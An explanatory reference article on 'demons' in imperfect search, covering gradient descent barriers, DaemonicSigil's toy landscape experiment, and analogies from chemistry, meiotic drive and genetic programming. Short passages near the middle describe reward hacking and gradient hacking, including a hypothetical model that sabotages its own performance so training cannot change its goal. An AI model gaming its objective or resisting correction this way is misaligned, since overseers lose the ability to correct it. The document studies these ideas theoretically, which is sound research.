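# How Training Can Exploit the Imperfections of Its Own Search

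## What does it mean for training to exploit its own search?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the network do a task well. The search is imperfect because it uses only the slope of the network's error at the current parameter values, moves in steps of finite size, and draws samples of the data instead of using all of it. In *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, suggested that such a search could produce patterns that survive because of its imperfections, hold the search where it is, and grow stronger the longer it stays there. He called these patterns "demons". Whether they occur in real neural networks is an open question, and they are not easy to define.

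### How gradient descent searches

Training scores a network by its loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on the data, such as the average squared gap between its predictions and the right answers. If we picture the parameters as a position on a map, the loss is the height of the land there. Two parameters give an ordinary hilly surface, but large networks have billions of parameters and therefore billions of directions in which to move.

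Gradient descent works out the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest ascent, and takes a step the opposite way. If θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and τ for the step size (practitioners say "learning rate"), the rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − τ∇L(θₜ).

Suppose a network has one parameter, x, and its loss is x². At x = 1 the gradient is 2, so a step size of 0.1 moves x to 0.8, then to 0.64, and so on towards the minimum at zero. A step size of 1.1 moves x to −1.2 and then to 1.44. The gradient is correct in both cases, but the larger steps overshoot the minimum by so much that the loss increases.

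Computing the gradient over all the data takes a lot of computation, so practitioners estimate it at each step from a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch. This method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, write it as the rule above with an extra term, −τξₜ, where ξₜ is a random error that averages to zero. The variance of ξₜ is inversely proportional to the batch size, so larger batches make the descent steadier.

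Theorists often simplify training by assuming exact gradients and letting the step size go to zero. The parameters θ then follow a smooth curve downhill, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). This idealisation, called gradient flow, can be analysed with differential equations. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) notes that considerably fewer works treat the discrete steps that computers take. The difference matters here because some of the imperfections in question disappear under gradient flow.

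### What stands in the way

From here on, "barrier" means a region between the search and a better solution where the loss is higher or progress is very slow or improbable.

When higher loss is the barrier, the search sits in a valley and a deeper valley lies beyond a ridge. Gradient flow never crosses the ridge, because it never goes uphill. SGD can cross by luck, but Furman and colleagues give the classical estimate that the average wait grows like e^(Δ/ε), where Δ is the height of the lowest pass out of the valley and ε is the scale of the noise. A pass ten times as high as the noise scale gives e¹⁰, about 22,000. Halving the step size halves ε and raises the figure to e²⁰, about 485 million. The units depend on the shape of the valley. The estimate holds for small noise and assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions. Furman and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic,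 but they expect the qualitative conclusion to hold without it.

Progress can be slow even without a ridge. At a saddle point, the ground is level but falls away in some direction. At an ordinary saddle, the search speeds up exponentially as it descends. If the loss falls as ½s² with distance s from the saddle, a search that starts at s = 0.001 reaches s = 1 in about 7 units of time. If the loss falls as s⁴ instead, the same search takes about 125,000 units, and for most of that time it barely moves, although a downhill path is always available.

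Progress can also be possible but very unlikely. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) studied paths of low loss that connect separately trained image classifiers. The loss hardly changes along these paths, but the surrounding walls get steeper towards the middle, so the noise in SGD tends to push a network back to where it came from.

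In all three cases the landscape stays fixed and the search fails to cross a barrier. Wentworth's idea is that the barrier may also grow because of where the search has gone.

### The ball and the walls

Wentworth introduced the idea with a story. A ball rolls down a hill, with a steep drop just to one side, behind a small bump. The ball jitters enough that it would eventually hop over a bump that size. But as it rolls on, the bump gets taller, until a hop is no longer realistic. The path narrows, twists and flattens, and the ball ends up moving slowly between high walls, with much lower ground all around.

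The walls began as chance bumps beside the ball's path. Now and then two neighbouring bumps pushed the ball in different directions; it followed one and left the other behind. Over many such forks, the bumps still next to the ball were those that steered it most effectively. From this Wentworth drew a pattern with four parts:

1. There is an optimisation process, such as gradient descent.
2. Its search is imperfect. Gradient descent, for example, has no information about a drop beyond a nearby bump.
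3. Something exploits the imperfection, as a high wall does by keeping the drop out of reach.
4. A feedback loop makes the exploitation more and more complete, and in effect a second optimisation process appears, with a different goal from the first.

"Exploit" implies no intention here. A bump has no plans, and it is still there only because the ball stayed beside it.

The essay gives examples of the pattern from chemistry, genetics and office life. A company searches for profit by trying whatever sounds good to its managers, and this imperfection lets managers favour projects that make them look good over projects that make money. This becomes self-reinforcing when one of those projects changes how the company evaluates managers, because looking good then depends even less on making money, and the next such change gets easier.

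The managers example has a mechanism that the ball example lacks. The commenter Raemon complained that the story never explains how bumps gain their power over the hill. Wentworth replied that he had no good mathematical description of how such things arise and did not know which features of the environment produce them. He ends his essay by leaving open when the instability occurs and whether anyone can quantify it.

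### Is a demon more than a local minimum?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, challenged this in the comments by asking how twisting walls differ from a simple crater. The crater is a local minimum, a point lower than everything right around it but not necessarily the lowest overall, and searches are well known to get stuck in local minima.

Wentworth conceded that there is no important difference in shape. The difference lies in the process that brings the ball there. The bumps compete, in the sense that the ball ends up beside at most one of them. He added that the landscape must be one where a bump that steers the ball now tends to keep steering it further along. He expected no demons on a surface that is just noise, with little resemblance between one place and the next.

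Kokotajlo accepted this and restated it. A search vulnerable to local minima takes the first one it falls into, or the first one that is big enough, whereas in the story something systematically picks the best wall. He then applied the test to his own example, EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that invented its own rules of thumb. One of these rules inserted its name as the creator of other useful rules, so EURISKO used it more often. Kokotajlo bet that no rival would ever displace this rule, and concluded that it was a "mere" local minimum after all.

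That verdict seems too quick. Unlike a crater, the rule reinforced itself, because each use produced credit, which led to more use. But it lacked competition, so there is room for a category between the crater and the demon.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that a self-reinforcing feedback loop is not yet an optimiser, and that an explanation of demons must show them making deliberate choices to reinforce themselves. He is right about the first point, but the second asks for too much, or at least for something different, since natural selection produces well-adapted organisms without deliberation. Wentworth had already said that he was agnostic about how intelligent demons are, because the optimiser he had in mind was the selection process, not the individual bump. A fairer objection to Wentworth's account is that a single ball may not provide much selection. Natural selection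 acts on millions of organisms that copy themselves, while the ball encounters only the bumps it happens to pass.

### Three grades

This reference distinguishes three grades, which the exchange suggests but nobody in it proposed. Most machine learning research on feedback in training does not use Wentworth's framing.

A *trap*, such as a crater, is a state that the search does not leave even though better states exist. Whether a state is a trap depends on the search procedure and the length of the run. As a commenter named yongqli pointed out, a programmer can always go back to a saved copy or restart from a random point.

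In a *self-reinforcing loop*, the present state changes the search so that the search goes further into that state. The waiting-time formula can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Let h be the height of a barrier measured in units of the noise scale, and let the chance of escape per unit of time be e^(−h), with the constant in front set to one for simplicity. If h stays at 5, the average wait is e⁵, or about 148 units, and the search is certain to escape eventually. Now suppose that a barrier-altering parameter, meaning one whose value changes how easily the search can move elsewhere, drifts steadily downhill along the valley, and that the barrier rises by 0.01 per unit of time as it drifts. The longer the search stays in the valley, the less likely it is to escape. The chances of escape, summed over all future time, come to e^(−5)/0.01, or about 0.67, so the probability of ever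 getting out is 1 − e^(−0.67), or about 49 per cent. About half the runs never leave, even though the barrier grows by less than a third in the first 148 units of time.

A *loop with selection* is a self-reinforcing loop in which several patterns compete and the one that holds the search best prevails. Suppose there is a second valley, whose barrier also starts at 5 but grows ten times as fast. Only about 6.5 per cent of the runs that enter it ever leave. If half the runs start in each valley, and every run that escapes from one falls into the other, where the barrier starts again at 5, about 72 per cent finish in the second valley. They do so because it holds the search better, and its loss need not be lower than that of the first. Wentworth calls a pattern produced by such a loop a "demon".

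A reader of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research that covered the essay in March 2020, doubted that selection distinguishes anything new. The reader argued that ordinary minima are also selected, since those with a wide catchment area attract more starting points. That is true, but in the ordinary case the starting point determines which minimum a run reaches. No run enters one minimum, leaves it and settles in another because the second is harder to leave.

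### Falling loss is no alibi

A harmful pattern need not raise the loss when the loss function is fixed. Under gradient flow, the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L‖², minus the squared length of the gradient. This rate is never positive, so the loss can only fall or stay constant. The pattern does harm by causing training to miss or delay a larger fall in the loss.

Suppose the valley floor drops by 0.001 per unit of time, while the ground behind the barrier is 3 lower. After 1,000 units, a run that stayed in the valley has lowered its loss by 1, and its loss curve looks healthy. But its loss is still at least 2 higher than that of a run that crossed the barrier at the start. Gradient descent also does nothing to keep the barrier low, because the gradient measures the slope only at the search's current position, and the barrier is somewhere else. Similarly, in the artificial landscape that DaemonicSigil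 built in *Tessellating Hills* (2020) to test Wentworth's idea, the loss falls for thousands of steps and then progress stops.

The guarantee that the loss never increases holds for gradient flow on a fixed loss function. Finite steps and minibatch noise can raise the loss temporarily, and if the loss function changes during training, the guarantee no longer applies.

### What the idea is not

One way to distinguish demons from similar, better-known ideas is to imagine a perfect search that could survey the whole landscape and go straight to the lowest point. Demons would disappear, because they depend on the search being imperfect.

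Implicit bias is the most closely related concept. Large networks usually have infinitely many settings that fit the training data exactly, and *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) defines implicit bias as the optimiser's inherent tendency towards some of these best solutions over others. Suppose the loss is zero only when two parameters, a and b, add up to 2. Gradient descent from a = b = 0 changes both by the same amount at each step, so it arrives at a = b = 1, the solution closest to the origin. Zhao (2026) treats the general case in *From Approximation to Emergence*. The search strongly favours one solution but doesn't miss a better one, because none exists. Implicit bias could start a loop if the solutions it favours also happen to raise barriers, but by itself it is neither a trap nor a loop.

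Reward hacking exploits the objective instead of the search. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of dirt it picks up can empty its bin on the floor and pick up the same dirt for more points. The designers chose the wrong scoring rule, and a perfect search would find the trick sooner.

A perfect search might also select a learned optimiser, which is a network that itself runs a search when it is in use. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) analysed this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and named it mesa-optimisation. For example, a network might learn to solve mazes by planning routes, and if every exit in training had a green door, it might be planning routes to green doors rather than to exits. Such a network may arise because planning is a good way to get low loss across many different mazes. In a summary of Wentworth's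 essay for the Alignment Newsletter, Asya contrasted learned optimisers with demons, which may or may not be optimisers and could appear even on a narrow task where planning brings no advantage.

Gradient hacking comes closest to what Ngo had asked for. In *Gradient hacking* (2019), Evan Hubinger used the term for a model that purposefully acts to make gradient descent update it in a particular way. His example is a model that checks whether its own goal is intact and fails badly if it is not. Any small change to the goal would then raise the loss, so gradient descent does not change the goal. Ngo's *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (2022) described a hypothesised phenomenon that depends on the model having knowledge about possible courses of training that the training algorithm does not use. The barrier in the two-valley calculation requires no such knowledge, since it rises because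 a parameter drifts and would rise even in a model too simple to represent anything about its own training.

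## Can a simple loss function produce such a loop?

The two-valley calculation in the previous section assumed that a barrier rises as the search drifts but did not explain why, so Raemon's complaint about bumps with unexplained powers applies to it too. In February 2020, a pseudonymous poster, DaemonicSigil, published an artificial landscape in which the search raises the barriers by its own movement. The example shows that this mechanism can produce a self-reinforcing loop in a simple setting. It is much less clear whether the run also involved selection.

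### A slope with adjustable hills

The loss function is

L(x) = −x₀ + ε Σⱼ xⱼ·splotchⱼ(x),

where x is a list of parameters x₀, x₁, …, xₙ and the sum runs from j = 1 to n. There is no neural network and no data, only a surface to descend.

The term −x₀ represents the real task. The loss falls by one for every unit that x₀ rises, so this term alone is an endless, even slope. The other term adds hills to the slope. Each splotch is a fixed random pattern of hills and hollows, made by adding a few sine waves, and it repeats every 2π (about 6.28) in every direction. The small constant ε keeps the hills low near the starting point.

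The factor xⱼ controls the height of splotch j. When xⱼ is zero, the splotch is absent. When xⱼ is 20, the hills are twice as tall as when it is 10, and when xⱼ is negative, hills and hollows change places. This makes xⱼ a barrier-altering parameter. But xⱼ is also one of the coordinates the search moves through, so its movement changes the height of the hills, whose slopes then affect how it moves next.

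The hills change slowly because ε is small. Each repeat of the pattern looks almost the same as the next, and the search has to move, say, ten repeats along x₇ before splotch 7 becomes a noticeably larger part of the landscape. So a ridge that steers the search now will probably keep steering it for a while. Wentworth thought a landscape must have this property before demons can appear.

Because the splotches repeat, raising x₀ by 2π and changing nothing else leaves their values the same and lowers the loss by exactly 2π. Every point on the surface therefore has a better one a short distance away. This means the surface has no lowest point, and any place where the search stops for good is a trap.

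### What happened in the run

DaemonicSigil's posted code uses sixteen extra parameters, so the search moves in seventeen dimensions. Each splotch consists of five waves. The code gives every wave a random strength and a random whole-number frequency from −2 to 2 in each of the seventeen directions. A wave with a frequency of zero in some direction does not vary in that direction, and the signs of the frequencies determine which way its ridges slant. The constant ε is 0.0025. All the parameters start at zero, so the hills initially have no height.

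Unlike ordinary gradient descent, the code scales the gradient to a length of 0.2 at every step, however steep the loss is, and then adds a random vector of about the same length. Over 5,000 steps, x₀ could rise by about 1,000 if every gradient step pointed straight along it.

For roughly the first 2,500 steps, x₀ rose steadily while the other sixteen parameters wandered more or less at random. Then a combination of splotches began to grow rapidly, using the steep slope along x₀. The growth slowed after about step 3,500. From about step 4,000 the search stayed in a local valley, where DaemonicSigil expected it to remain indefinitely. The published charts show one run, with no averaging over different landscapes or noise.

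### How tall the hills must be

The search can rest only where the slope is zero in every direction. Along x₀ the slope is

−1 + ε Σⱼ xⱼ ∂₀splotchⱼ,

where ∂₀splotchⱼ is the steepness of splotch j along x₀. The −1 is the constant downhill pull. For the hills to cancel it, the sum must reach 1/ε, which is 400.

The way the code draws its waves allows a rough estimate, made for this reference, of how large the xⱼ must be to stop the search. On average, a wave's squared slope along x₀ equals its squared frequency in that direction. The possible frequencies are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and their squares average 2. The squared slopes of a splotch's five waves add up to about 10, so its typical slope is √10, or about 3.2. A single splotch could then stop the search once its xⱼ reached about 126. If all sixteen xⱼ were equally large and the slopes combined at random, the total would be four times as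 steep as one splotch, and each xⱼ would need to reach only about 32.

These figures are rough. Hills are steeper in some places than their typical slope, and one such place may be enough to stop the search, which lowers the requirement. But even if a slope cancels the pull along x₀, there may be a way around it in one of the other sixteen directions, and strong noise can carry the search over a low wall.

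The estimate is good enough to rule out the explanation that the xⱼ wandered into the danger zone by chance. The noise is spread over seventeen directions, so each parameter receives a random push of about 0.2/√17, or 0.049, per step. Random pushes mostly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number. After 5,000 steps, noise alone would typically have moved an xⱼ by about 3.4. Reaching 32 would take about 425,000 steps, or about 47,000 even in a place three times as steep as usual. DaemonicSigil's search stopped after 4,000, so the hills themselves seem to have been driving the xⱼ outwards.

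A commenter raised a different worry, about the fixed step length. In a narrow valley with steep sides, the sideways slope can use up nearly all of each step. If the sideways slope is ten times the forward slope, only about 0.02 of a 0.2 step goes forwards, and x₀ slows to a tenth of its former speed without meeting any wall. The reply was that splotches also vary along x₀, so they can oppose the forward motion directly. That is correct and shows that real walls are possible on this surface, but it does not show that a wall, rather than the step rule, caused the slowdown in this run.

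### How a ridge makes itself taller

According to DaemonicSigil, a ridge can divert some of the motion along x₀ into other parameters. If a ridge in splotch 7 diverts it in a way that raises x₇, splotch 7 gets stronger and then diverts the search more effectively.

On a map where x₀ points east and x₇ points north, the ground slopes down to the east, and a single wave belonging to splotch 7 adds parallel valleys that run slightly north of east. A search that stays in one of these valleys moves mostly east, downhill, but also drifts north. This raises x₇, so the valley gets deeper as the search moves along it.

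The valley does not need to be very deep to hold the search. Let a be the height of the wave, k₀ its frequency along x₀, and K² the sum of its squared frequencies in all seventeen directions. If one ignores noise and every other wave, the valley holds the search when

a ≥ |k₀|/K².

Suppose that k₀ is 1, the wave's frequency along x₇ is −2, and its other frequencies are typical. Then K² is about 35, and a height of 1/35, or 0.029, is enough. A wave of typical strength reaches this height when x₇ is about 8, far below the 126 at which splotch 7 could block the search alone. The threshold is lower because the valley runs almost parallel to the direction the search is already going, so the wave only has to deflect the search slightly, which takes much less height than stopping it.

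Once the valley holds the search, x₇ rises by 2/35, or about 0.057, for each unit of distance travelled. The middle phase of the run lasted about 1,500 steps, or some 300 units of distance, so x₇ would rise by about 17, from 8 to 25. This calculation is again this reference's own and includes only one of the eighty waves, but it gives the right order of magnitude. It also suggests why the first phase was quiet, since no valley is deep enough to hold the search until some xⱼ has drifted far enough from zero.

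A single wave can never stop the search because its valleys go on forever. The search stops when ridges at different angles cross, and by then they have all had time to grow.

Suppose the frequency along x₇ is +2 instead of −2, with everything else the same. The valley then runs slightly south of east. A search that follows it lowers x₇ towards zero, which makes the valley shallower, and the search soon leaves it. So following a ridge may strengthen or flatten it, depending on its slant, and only ridges that strengthen can keep the search from leaving.

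### Does the best wall win?

So far this is a self-reinforcing loop, but DaemonicSigil also claimed that splotches are selected, with those that best steer the search growing at the expense of the rest. One commenter accidentally tested this. The commenter cut the sixteen extra parameters to one and raised ε to 0.10 to draw the landscape in three dimensions, and the search still got stuck.

With one extra parameter there is only one splotch, so it has no others to compete with. DaemonicSigil noticed this and at first worried that the model did not depend on selection after all. DaemonicSigil then tried other random seeds (the starting numbers that determine all the random draws in a program) and was reassured to find some, such as 1725, for which the search did not get stuck.

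The commenter objected that seed 1725 happens to produce ridges at exact right angles to x₀, which cannot divert the search sideways, and that this coincidence should become exponentially less likely as dimensions are added. This holds in the posted code, where a wave is perpendicular to the path only if its frequency is zero in every extra direction. The chance of that is one in five with one extra parameter and about one in 150 billion with sixteen. Even with seed 1725, progress dropped sharply after about 15,000 steps when the run went on for longer. The commenter suggested that the search gets stuck on the first slanting ridge it meets.

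The commenter's argument is stronger here. Some landscapes fail to trap the search, but this shows only that they lack a suitable ridge. It does not show that ridges compete when a landscape has several, which Kokotajlo's test in the comments on Wentworth's essay requires.

But the one-parameter version is also poor evidence about the original. Its ε is forty times as large, so walls appear once x₁ reaches only about 3.2, and noise alone would typically carry it that far in about 500 steps. A search this noisy would escape walls that had only just appeared, so chance may not be the whole explanation. Even so, the one-parameter version could get stuck with hardly any feedback and no selection, while the original could not.

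DaemonicSigil's view also has some support. When a ridge flattens itself, the search leaves it and can then be caught by another. If this happened several times before step 2,500, the ridge that finally kept the search had outlasted the others, which is at least a weak form of selection. That would also be consistent with the search staying on the first ridge that both catches it and grows. The published account describes only the combination that took hold, so it is not enough to choose between these two interpretations.

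### A rigged example

Another commenter asked why anyone should expect natural search problems to behave like this. A pattern might be sophisticated enough to detect which direction strengthens it, or it might push in such a direction by luck. The commenter thought the model was a case of luck, but a contrived one, because the factor xⱼ guarantees that some direction strengthens each splotch.

DaemonicSigil agreed that the model is contrived and reveals little about how common demons are, but found it interesting because it shows that they can form in a situation simple enough to understand completely. Asya commented similarly in the Alignment Newsletter that the space clearly needs a fairly specific shape, and that the natural next question is what produces such shapes.

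That seems fair, though the loop is only partly rigged. DaemonicSigil built in the rule that distance along xⱼ makes splotch j taller. The random waves and the path the search takes through them determine which splotches will push the search in the direction that strengthens them, and whether any will do so before the run ends.

Real networks have far more than seventeen dimensions, and one commenter asked whether the effect would survive in 10,000, since more dimensions offer more ways out of a local minimum. Much later, someone ran the same experiment with 1,000 extra parameters and 10,000 steps. They thought the search seemed to be heading for a minimum, but were unsure whether the settings suited a problem of that size. Others have taken the result as weak evidence that extra dimensions make demons less likely. The result is little evidence for either reading, because it comes from a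 single run with untuned settings that ended before the outcome was clear.

### Experiments that would decide it

The model is so small that it would be cheap to settle most of these disputes. The experiments below are proposals, not results.

One could test for the loop by replacing the factor xⱼ in the second term with a constant c. The hills would keep their shapes and slants but stay the same height wherever the search went. With c at 3.4, about as far as noise alone would move an xⱼ in 5,000 steps, the hills would typically contribute a slope of 0.11 against a pull of 1, so the search should continue freely. If it did, and the original version still got stuck, the growth of the hills would explain why. If the version with constant c also got stuck, the loop would not be needed to trap the search. Raising c in stages until the search stopped would also show how tall the hills need to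 be to trap it, which would check the estimate of 32.

Running the search with ordinary gradient steps, which shrink as the loss flattens, would test whether the fixed step length affects the result. The steps need to be small enough that the search does not bounce between the sides of a valley. If x₀ still stops, the wall is real. If x₀ moves briskly in this run but only crawls in the original, the step rule caused much of the third phase.

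Selection is harder to test, partly because the posted code uses one seed for both the landscape and the noise. With separate seeds, one could run the same landscape several hundred times with different noise and record which splotch leads (has the largest |xⱼ|) at every step. If the search gets caught on the first suitable ridge, the splotch that leads when growth begins should nearly always lead at the end, and different noise should often produce a different final leader. If there is selection, the leader should change during the run, and splotches that hold the search better should take the lead more often.

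One could also count which splotches win over many landscapes. Each splotch's strength would have to be measured before the search starts, for example by using the random frequencies and strengths to calculate how quickly its ridges raise its own xⱼ. With sixteen splotches and 200 landscapes, the strongest would win 12 or 13 times by luck, give or take three or four. Winning 25 times or more would indicate that strength matters. A more direct test would be to double the height of one randomly chosen splotch in each landscape and see how much more often it wins.

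A high count would not be enough without a record of which splotch led at each point. The strongest splotch might win without displacing any other, because the search usually reaches it first.

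## What conditions does a loop need, and do neural networks meet them?

DaemonicSigil's surface produces a self-reinforcing loop partly because its author gave it parameters that set the height of its hills. Nobody designs the loss of a real network that way, so it matters which features of a search problem can produce such a loop without being designed to. Chemistry, genetics and a branch of computer science called genetic programming each offer a case in which something inside a search changes how the search proceeds, and may spread as a result. These cases suggest five conditions for a loop. Neural networks meet some of them fairly clearly, but it is doubtful that they meet the last.

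### Catalysts that make more of themselves

Wentworth's essay begins with an example from chemistry. A mixture of molecules tends to move towards states of lower free energy, which is roughly the energy still available to drive reactions. It gets there through random collisions, but in most reactions the molecules must collide hard enough to loosen their old bonds before new ones can form. The energy needed to cross this barrier is called the activation energy. A reaction's rate falls exponentially as its activation energy rises, much as the chance that SGD crosses a ridge falls exponentially with the ridge's height.

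A catalyst lowers the activation energy of a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. At room temperature, lowering the barrier by 20 kilojoules per mole makes a reaction about 3,200 times faster. This steers the mixture, because it mostly goes where the barriers are low, even if a state of much lower energy lies behind a higher barrier.

A reaction usually doesn't change the amount of its catalyst. But if the reaction produces its own catalyst, each new molecule speeds up the production of the next, and the quantity grows exponentially until the raw materials run short. If two such catalysts use the same raw materials, the one that multiplies faster displaces the other. Wentworth suggests that life began like this. He names no particular molecules, so his account is a sketch and not evidence, but each step is ordinary chemistry. Barriers can fall as well as rise in this loop, and either change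 can determine where a search ends up.

### Genes that bias their own inheritance

Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two at random to each offspring. Because both copies are equally likely to be passed on, a gene variant normally spreads only if it helps its carriers leave more offspring. A variant that is passed on instead of the other copy more than half the time can spread even if it harms its carriers.

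Fruit flies have a natural example, a group of genes called Segregation Distorter. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) describes how these genes kill sperm that carry the other copy of the chromosome, if that copy contains a particular target sequence. Most of the surviving sperm therefore carry Segregation Distorter. Biologists call this kind of bias meiotic drive, after meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm.

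*Integrating multiplexing into confineable gene drives effectively overrides resistance in Anopheles stephensi* describes an engineered gene in a malaria mosquito that copies itself onto the partner chromosome. Mosquitoes that started with one copy passed it to 93.3 per cent of their offspring in one version and 97.4 per cent in another, instead of the 50 per cent expected from ordinary inheritance. To check that the gene was not eliminating the partner chromosome, the researchers put a visible marker on that chromosome. The marker reached 48.3 and 49.6 per cent of the offspring, as expected if the gene spreads by copying, whereas elimination would have made the marker rarer.

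A standard formula shows how quickly such a gene could spread. Let p be its share of all the copies in the population, and let k be the rate at which carriers of a single copy pass it on. If mating is random and the gene does no harm, its share in the next generation is

p′ = p + p(1 − p)(2k − 1).

With a fair lottery, k is ½ and the gene's share stays constant. With k at 0.974, a gene that starts at 1 per cent passes 50 per cent in seven generations and 97 per cent in nine. Even a very harmful gene can spread this way, because while it is rare, its carriers only need to leave more than 1/(2k) times as many offspring as other individuals, or about 51 per cent as many.

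Natural drivers harm the organisms that carry them. Bradshaw, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of meiotic drive*, found that stalk-eyed flies with a driving X chromosome were less able to produce ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, and ate more to compensate. Because of this harm, selection favours any other gene that suppresses the driver. *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* describes the result as an arms race between drivers and the rest of the genome. Chang and colleagues attribute the low frequency of Segregation Distorter in a natural population to widespread suppressors, so a loop can stall even after it has started.

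It is unclear how often such loops start. *A method to screen for meiotic drive using embryonic markers* notes that known drivers are uncommon, but researchers discovered most of them by luck, usually because a strong driver was linked to a visible trait. Weak drivers may go unnoticed.

### Inert code in evolved programs

Genetic programming scores a population of computer programs on a task and makes new ones largely by crossover, which replaces a random piece of one good program with a random piece of another. Over many generations the programs tend to get much longer without getting much better, which researchers call bloat. Much of the extra code is inert, like the code inside the brackets in x + 0 × (…), which doesn't affect the result.

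Inert code may spread because it gives crossover more places to cut, so the working code is cut less often. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) traces this idea to Andrew Singleton. Suppose a program has 20 working instructions and any cut among them breaks it. With 20 inert instructions added, half the cuts break it, and with 80 added, one in five does. If the two versions breed equally often, the longer one leaves 1.6 times as many working offspring per generation (0.8/0.5) and about 110 times as many working descendants after ten generations.

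The protection also makes a better program harder to reach by crossover, because with 80 inert instructions, four cuts in five don't change what the program does. Inert code therefore raises what this report calls a barrier of improbable progress.

The evidence for this account is decent but not conclusive. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites several studies that support it, and findings that crossover harms programs more often than it improves them. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* reports that deleting inert code in every generation makes the final programs significantly worse, as one would expect if that code had been protecting something. But *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) still calls protection only "one prominent theory", and there are several rival theories.

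One rival explanation for why programs grow doesn't depend on protection. *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) explains that there are many more long ways than short ways to write the same program, so a search that keeps whatever works will drift towards longer programs. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) covers another explanation, called removal bias. Inert code tends to sit in small pieces at the ends of a program's branches, and replacing one of these with a piece of average size makes the program longer without breaking it.

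A third rival explanation is that crossover leaves the average program length unchanged but produces many short programs. If these are too short to do the task, selection discards them and the average rises. These explanations can all be partly true. Bloat is well documented, but the self-reinforcing loop is only one contested explanation for it. Removing crossover would help separate these explanations, because inert code would then have nothing to protect against.

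### Five conditions

The three cases suggest that a self-reinforcing loop needs the following:

1. The search is imperfect, so it can miss better states. Molecules collide at random, inheritance is a lottery, and crossover cuts without regard to what the code does.
2. The search space is rich enough to contain patterns that happen to steer the search.
3. Some of these patterns alter barriers. They make some moves easier or harder, as a catalyst does to reactions.
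4. The landscape is regular enough that what steers the search now also steers it later. A gene that biases inheritance in one generation does so again in the next.
5. Being visited makes a pattern stronger. The reaction that a catalyst speeds up has to produce more of the catalyst.

Wentworth named two of these conditions in his essay, the imperfection and the rich, structured search space, and raised a third, the regularity of the landscape, in the comments. The other two come from working through the cases. A loop with selection also needs several patterns that compete, as the catalysts compete for raw materials.

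The link from being visited to growing stronger is easy to overlook. A commenter named romeostevensit pointed out that the rolling-ball story lacks it, since the ball's motion does nothing to maintain the walls. Another exchange in the comments shows why the link matters. Wentworth had mentioned a gene that makes its carriers have only sons, and Ngo doubted that it could spread, because parents who have daughters do better as males become common. Ngo withdrew the objection when he found that the gene can sit on the Y chromosome, which fathers pass to all their sons and none of their daughters. A father who has only sons therefore passes on about twice as many copies as he would if half his children were daughters. On most other chromosomes, the same bias towards sons would not produce more copies of the gene.

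Wentworth did not quantify the conditions, but the earlier calculation for a rising barrier gives a partial answer. If the barrier starts at height h, in units of the noise scale, and rises at a rate g, the chances of escape add up to e^(−h)/g. This total equals one when the barrier rises by one unit in the average time the search would need to cross it at its original height, and about 37 per cent of runs then never escape. At a tenth of this growth rate, only about one run in 22,000 never escapes, and at ten times the rate about 90 per cent never do. So a loop has to strengthen its barrier at least about as fast as the noise would otherwise carry the search across it.

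### A surface that contains almost any picture

Gradient descent is clearly imperfect, and an early experiment suggested that networks also have a very rich search space. In *Loss Landscape Sightseeing with Multi-Point Optimization*, Skorokhodov and Burtsev (2019) searched the parameter space of a small image classifier for flat, two-dimensional slices in which the loss formed a chosen picture. Each point in a slice is a complete set of weights. They adjusted the position and orientation of the slice until the loss was low at the dark points of the picture and high at the light ones. Every pattern of adequate size that they tried appeared clearly.

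This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Three sets of the classifier's parameters define a slice, and each set has about 150,000 numbers, judging by the classifier's published design. The experiment could therefore adjust about 460,000 numbers to fit a picture that usually had 2,500 pixels. Training also never chooses a slice to match a picture. The experiment shows that odd shapes exist somewhere on the surface, but a loop needs one beside the path that training takes.

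Skorokhodov and Burtsev also found that random black-and-white patterns were much harder to fit when the network used batch normalisation, a common technique that standardises its internal signals over each minibatch. They concluded that batch normalisation makes the surface smoother. This has mixed implications for Wentworth's idea, because a smoother surface probably has fewer strange walls, but a ridge on it is also more likely to continue in the same direction.

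### The same function with different curvature

Neural networks have barrier-altering parameters, and a model with two weights is enough to show one. Let the output be f = a·b·x, and let the correct output be 1 when x is 1. The loss is half the squared error, ½(ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both give zero loss and compute the same function for every x.

The loss curves much more sharply around the second point than around the first. When ab = 1, the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has eigenvalues 0 and a² + b². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which a and b change but their product does not. The other eigenvalue is the sharpness, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. It is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second.

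Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance along the sharpest direction by 1 − τλ, where τ is the step size and λ the sharpness. The distance shrinks only if τ is below 2/λ, so the largest stable step is 1 at the first point and about 0.02 at the second.

Suppose we use a step size of 0.1 at a = 10 and nudge b from 0.1 to 0.101. The output rises from 1 to 1.01. After one step it is about 0.91, and after two it is about 1.81, so the error grows ninefold with each step. At a = b = 1, the same step size works well.

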